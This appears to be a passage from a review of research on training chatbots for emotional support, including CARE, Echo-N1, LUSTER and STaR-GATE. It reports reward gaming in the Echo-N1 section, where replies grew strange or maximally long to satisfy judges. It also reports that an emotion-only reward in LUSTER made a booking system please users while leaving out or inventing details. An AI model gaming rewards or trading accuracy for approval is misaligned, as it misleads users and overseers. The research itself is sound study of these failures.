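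Changing the criteria each turn seems to matter more than changing the weights. When Huang and colleagues used new criteria for each turn but fixed the three weights at one third, the score on the Sentient Benchmark fell from 91.4 to 64.2. When they fixed the criteria and let the weights change, it fell to 41.6. Changing the weights alone can't account for the fact that "validate the feeling" can mean quite different things for a leaking pipe and an estranged son.

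Fifteen people with backgrounds in psychology also read 30 conversations each and picked the best of three replies, without knowing which model had written which. Excluding ties, they chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. This is good evidence that the gain isn't confined to LLM judges. But the readers chose RLVER and MICA about equally often, although the two models' scores on the Sentient Benchmark had differed by as much as 32 points. The readers were judging single replies written to somebody else, so both results could be right, but a large lead with a simulated user may not be noticeable to a human reader.

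CARE didn't reduce general ability on the tests the researchers ran. Across four models, programming scores rose by an average of 5.8 points, mathematics scores stayed almost the same, and instruction-following changed by no more than 2.6 points in either direction. It isn't clear why training in emotional support should improve programming, so that gain needs replication. These tests may also miss the most likely harm, which is an increase in factual errors. Warmth training in the Oxford study caused such an increase but hardly affected school mathematics, and neither RLVER's nor CARE's checks on general ability included factual questions from upset users.

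### How chatbots game rewards for empathy

A chatbot can also raise its reward without supporting people any better. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happened when researchers at the company NatureSelect trained Qwen3-32B as a companion chatbot, rewarding it for sounding human and for being empathic.

At first, the reward came from leading language models that judged whether a reply sounded human. It kept rising while the replies became stranger. The judges did no better than guessing: Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%. On a collection of the strange replies, none of the three was right more than about a third of the time.

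The researchers then trained their own judges. One saw only the reply and was right 91% of the time on both ordinary and strange examples. But a chatbot trained with this judge learned to write natural-sounding sentences that ignored the logic of the conversation. Another judge, which also saw the earlier messages, was right on 89% of ordinary examples and only 31% of strange ones, yet it was the only one that worked as a reward. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be when a chatbot is trained to score well.

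The empathy reward had a similar problem. A conventional reward model picked the better of two replies in 98% of test cases, compared with 93% for a judge that wrote out its reasoning first. But when Zhang and colleagues used the conventional model in training, the chatbot's replies grew until they reached the maximum length. The preferred replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer, and it had learned to favour length itself. Reward models trained on ordinary chatbot comparisons have the same bias.

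Comparing each reply with a reasonably good reference reply delayed the runaway growth in reply length from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Rounding the reward to 1 for a better reply and 0 for a worse one also delayed it, probably because a chatbot that has already beaten the reference gains no reward by adding another paragraph. When the judge reasoned first, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not reach the maximum length.

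The finished chatbot succeeded with 14 of 30 simulated users, while the original Qwen3-32B succeeded with none. Its other results were mixed:

| Test | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 79.0 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Chinese general knowledge | 44.0 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Conversational basics | 45.5 | 29.1 | 34.5 |

The last test covers remembering what somebody said, keeping track of who is speaking, handling time and using common sense. The published percentages fit a test of 55 questions, which would make the overall drop only six answers. The drop is still a concern for a companion chatbot, which can't stay attuned to people for long if it loses track of what they have told it. Most of the drop came from SFT. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to the training mixture, which was dominated by role-play and contained just 4.45% high-quality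 companion conversations. LLM judges scored the empathy tests, so those results don't show whether real users would prefer the new chatbot.

### Completing a booking and keeping the customer happy

The methods so far reward social success and check afterwards that nothing else got worse. In task dialogue, such as booking a hotel, researchers can measure social and task success directly and reward both at once. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents LUSTER, a system that does this.

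At each turn, LUSTER first labels the user's emotion, such as dissatisfied or apologetic. It then works out what the user is looking for, searches a database and decides on an action, such as offering a hotel. Before writing the reply, it chooses a manner, such as compassionate or enthusiastic. The system learned these steps from about 8,400 conversations in which people played the assistant, and reinforcement learning then refined them.

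The emotional reward depends on how a reply compares with the alternatives. LUSTER writes several replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacts to each with a positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) emotion. The reward is

emotional reward = (reaction − average reaction) / standard deviation of the reactions

Suppose a customer is angry because the hotel is full. Three of the system's replies leave the customer angry, and a fourth brings them back to neutral. The reactions are scored −1, −1, −1 and 0, with an average of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives the calming reply a reward of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. A reward based on the reaction alone would have given the calming reply zero, even though it was the only one that improved the customer's mood.

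A second reward estimates how much the latest move improves the chance of completing the task. Feng and colleagues add the two rewards together, with a weight on the task. They then tested different combinations in 3,000 simulated conversations each. A conversation counts as successful only if the user gets the information requested, the place meets the user's conditions and the system makes any booking required:

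| Training | Llama 3.2 3B: task success | Llama: user sentiment | Phi-3.5 mini: task success | Phi: user sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No emotion, no reinforcement learning | 54.4% | 0.327 | 47.2% | 0.299 |
| Emotion labels only | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Labels and emotional reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Labels and task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Labels and both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

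Training Llama with the emotional reward alone made simulated users happiest, but it lowered task success by more than five points and made the system leave out or invent more details. Users could therefore be pleased by a reply that contained the wrong information. Rewarding both user happiness and task success raised both scores above the starting point, though users were less happy than with the emotional reward alone.

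The trade-off isn't universal, since the emotional reward alone raised task success for Phi. It is also unclear how much the emotional reward adds to the task reward. For Llama, adding it raised success from 56.9% to 58.0%, less than one standard error of the difference. For Phi, sentiment was slightly lower with both rewards than with the task reward alone.

When Feng and colleagues prompted a booking system based on GPT-4o mini to consider the user's emotions, its success rate barely changed, going from 32.3% to 32.0%, and user sentiment stayed at 0.23. The system tended to give all its information in long replies and finish quickly, so it had few chances to adapt.

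Amazon Mechanical Turk workers tested LUSTER by carrying out assigned booking tasks, then said whether they had received all the information and rated how they felt from 1 to 5. LUSTER scored 91% for success and 4.22 for feeling, compared with 88% and 4.05 for the version without emotion labels or reinforcement learning. Each version received only about 100 ratings, so the three-point difference in success could easily be chance. The workers also had less at stake than someone who actually needs a room.

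The system's behaviour changed more clearly. It asked for clarification in 73% of these conversations, compared with 53% for the simpler version, and ended warmly in 22%, compared with 10%. Apologies became only slightly more common. Preference optimisation on general data had made small chatbots ask fewer questions, so it is encouraging to see a sign that a different reward can make them ask more. However, the two versions differed in the emotion labels and both rewards, and the task reward alone might have taught the system to ask about missing details.

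### Teaching a model to ask, and to vary its approach

Other researchers train the choice of move itself. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, taught Mistral 7B to ask questions before answering everyday requests. For each request, GPT-4 read a description of an imaginary person and wrote an ideal answer for them. Mistral knew only the request. In ten separate attempts, it asked up to three questions, which another model answered as that person. The researchers kept the attempt with the highest value of

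log P(ideal answer | request, questions and answers)

calculated with the original Mistral. In one example, an astrophysicist at a remote station in the Andes wants to prepare for a job interview. The ideal answer tells her to check her internet connection, since the interview will probably be online. A question that reveals where she lives makes this advice more predictable, so the method favours it over one about her hobbies.

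Andukuri and colleagues then trained Mistral on the questions from the best attempts and on its own final answers. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's 72% of the time. When other models played the person, the best rates were 65% and 62%. Leaving the final answers out of the training made the model worse than the original, because it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions. Training on GPT-4's ideal answers also failed, because the model learned to state personal details it hadn't been given.

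Better questions account for only part of the gain. When the original Mistral wrote the final answers using the trained model's questions and the replies to them, the win rate rose to at most 57%. Most of the improvement seems to have come from learning to use the replies. The experiment also fixed the number of questions in advance, so the model never had to decide whether to ask one, which is the hard part in the driver's case. No real users took part, and Andukuri and colleagues did not test whether the training affected other abilities.

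A model may instead rely on the same few moves whatever the person says. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, tried to correct this with a reward that depends on how well the model already knows the right move. They had it respond ten times to each conversation and counted how often it chose the same strategy as the original human supporter. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward is

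reward = share of correct choices + consistency, if at least one choice was correct

reward = share of correct choices + variety, if none was correct

Variety is the entropy of the ten choices, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and consistency is 1 minus variety. Suppose there are eight strategies and the human supporter asked a question. A model that asks a question six times and gives advice four times has a variety of 0.32, so it earns 0.6 for matching the supporter and 0.68 for consistency, or 1.28 in total. If it gives advice all ten times, it earns nothing. If it spreads its choices evenly over five wrong strategies, it earns its variety score of 0.77, which encourages it to try something else.

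These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on conversations between crowdworkers, where a higher accuracy score and a lower bias score are better:

| Method | Accuracy (macro-F1) | Bias towards favourite strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 8.1 | 2.22 |
| Prompt with two examples | 12.4 | 1.19 |
| SFT | 22.1 | 1.79 |
| SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 1.73 |
| SFT and the new reward | 26.2 | 1.12 |

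The new reward reduced bias without reducing accuracy. Zhou and colleagues write that SFT and ordinary reinforcement learning increase bias, but both produced less bias than the plain prompt. They produced more bias than the prompt with examples and two methods in which the model revised its first reply. On a second dataset, which ChatGPT generated, bias was barely lower with the new reward than with ordinary reinforcement learning (0.64 compared with 0.65).

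The accuracy score of 26 is low, but the measure accepts only what one supporter did, and trained counsellors often disagree about when to ask a question. Three annotators also compared replies in 50 conversations. They found the new model's replies more satisfying in 41% of comparisons and those of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in 25%, with ties in the rest. The researchers measured strategy choice and support quality, but not mathematics, factual accuracy or other task abilities.

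### Training the inference behind the reply

Choosing the right response depends on working out what the person needs, which RLVER trains indirectly. Under its reward for emotional support, versions that replied without reasoning first tended to settle on safe, formulaic phrases such as "I'm here for you". With PPO, an LLM judge scored the version that reasoned first higher for insight and depth of empathy, while the version that replied directly was better at offering solutions.

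The simulated users also affected what the model learned. When trained with users who revealed little, the reasoning version still gained insight but became worse at offering solutions. Wang and colleagues suggest that most of these conversations never reached the point where advice would have been welcome, so the model had no chance to practise giving it. Training for social success can therefore weaken practical help when the training conversations rarely call for it.

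A more direct approach is to reward correct inferences. The expert-written questions for *Social-R1* are partly meant for this kind of training, and they have known answers, so scoring them doesn't require a judge to estimate how someone felt. Such training may not be enough to improve replies. In EYT-Bench, turning reasoning on made models much better at identifying what a user wanted but barely changed their empathy scores. LUSTER's emotion labels alone raised task success by only 0.3 points for both models.

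In Echo-N1, the reward comes from a judge that first infers from the recent conversation what kind of support the person would welcome, then decides whether the reply provides it. Zhang and colleagues don't rely on stated preferences, because someone who says they like enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical help during a stressful week. For the training data, a language model described each person's needs and wrote a range of replies, and the human annotator who had worked on the original conversation checked both.

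Real conversations also supplied some of the chatbot's own training data. Pairs of people chatted for four or five days, long enough to go from small talk to some familiarity. Unlike single forum posts, these chats show how support changes as people get to know each other. The judge was less accurate on unfamiliar replies. It picked the better reply in both orders of presentation in 93% of cases when the replies came from the same source as its training data, but in 69% when another model had written them.
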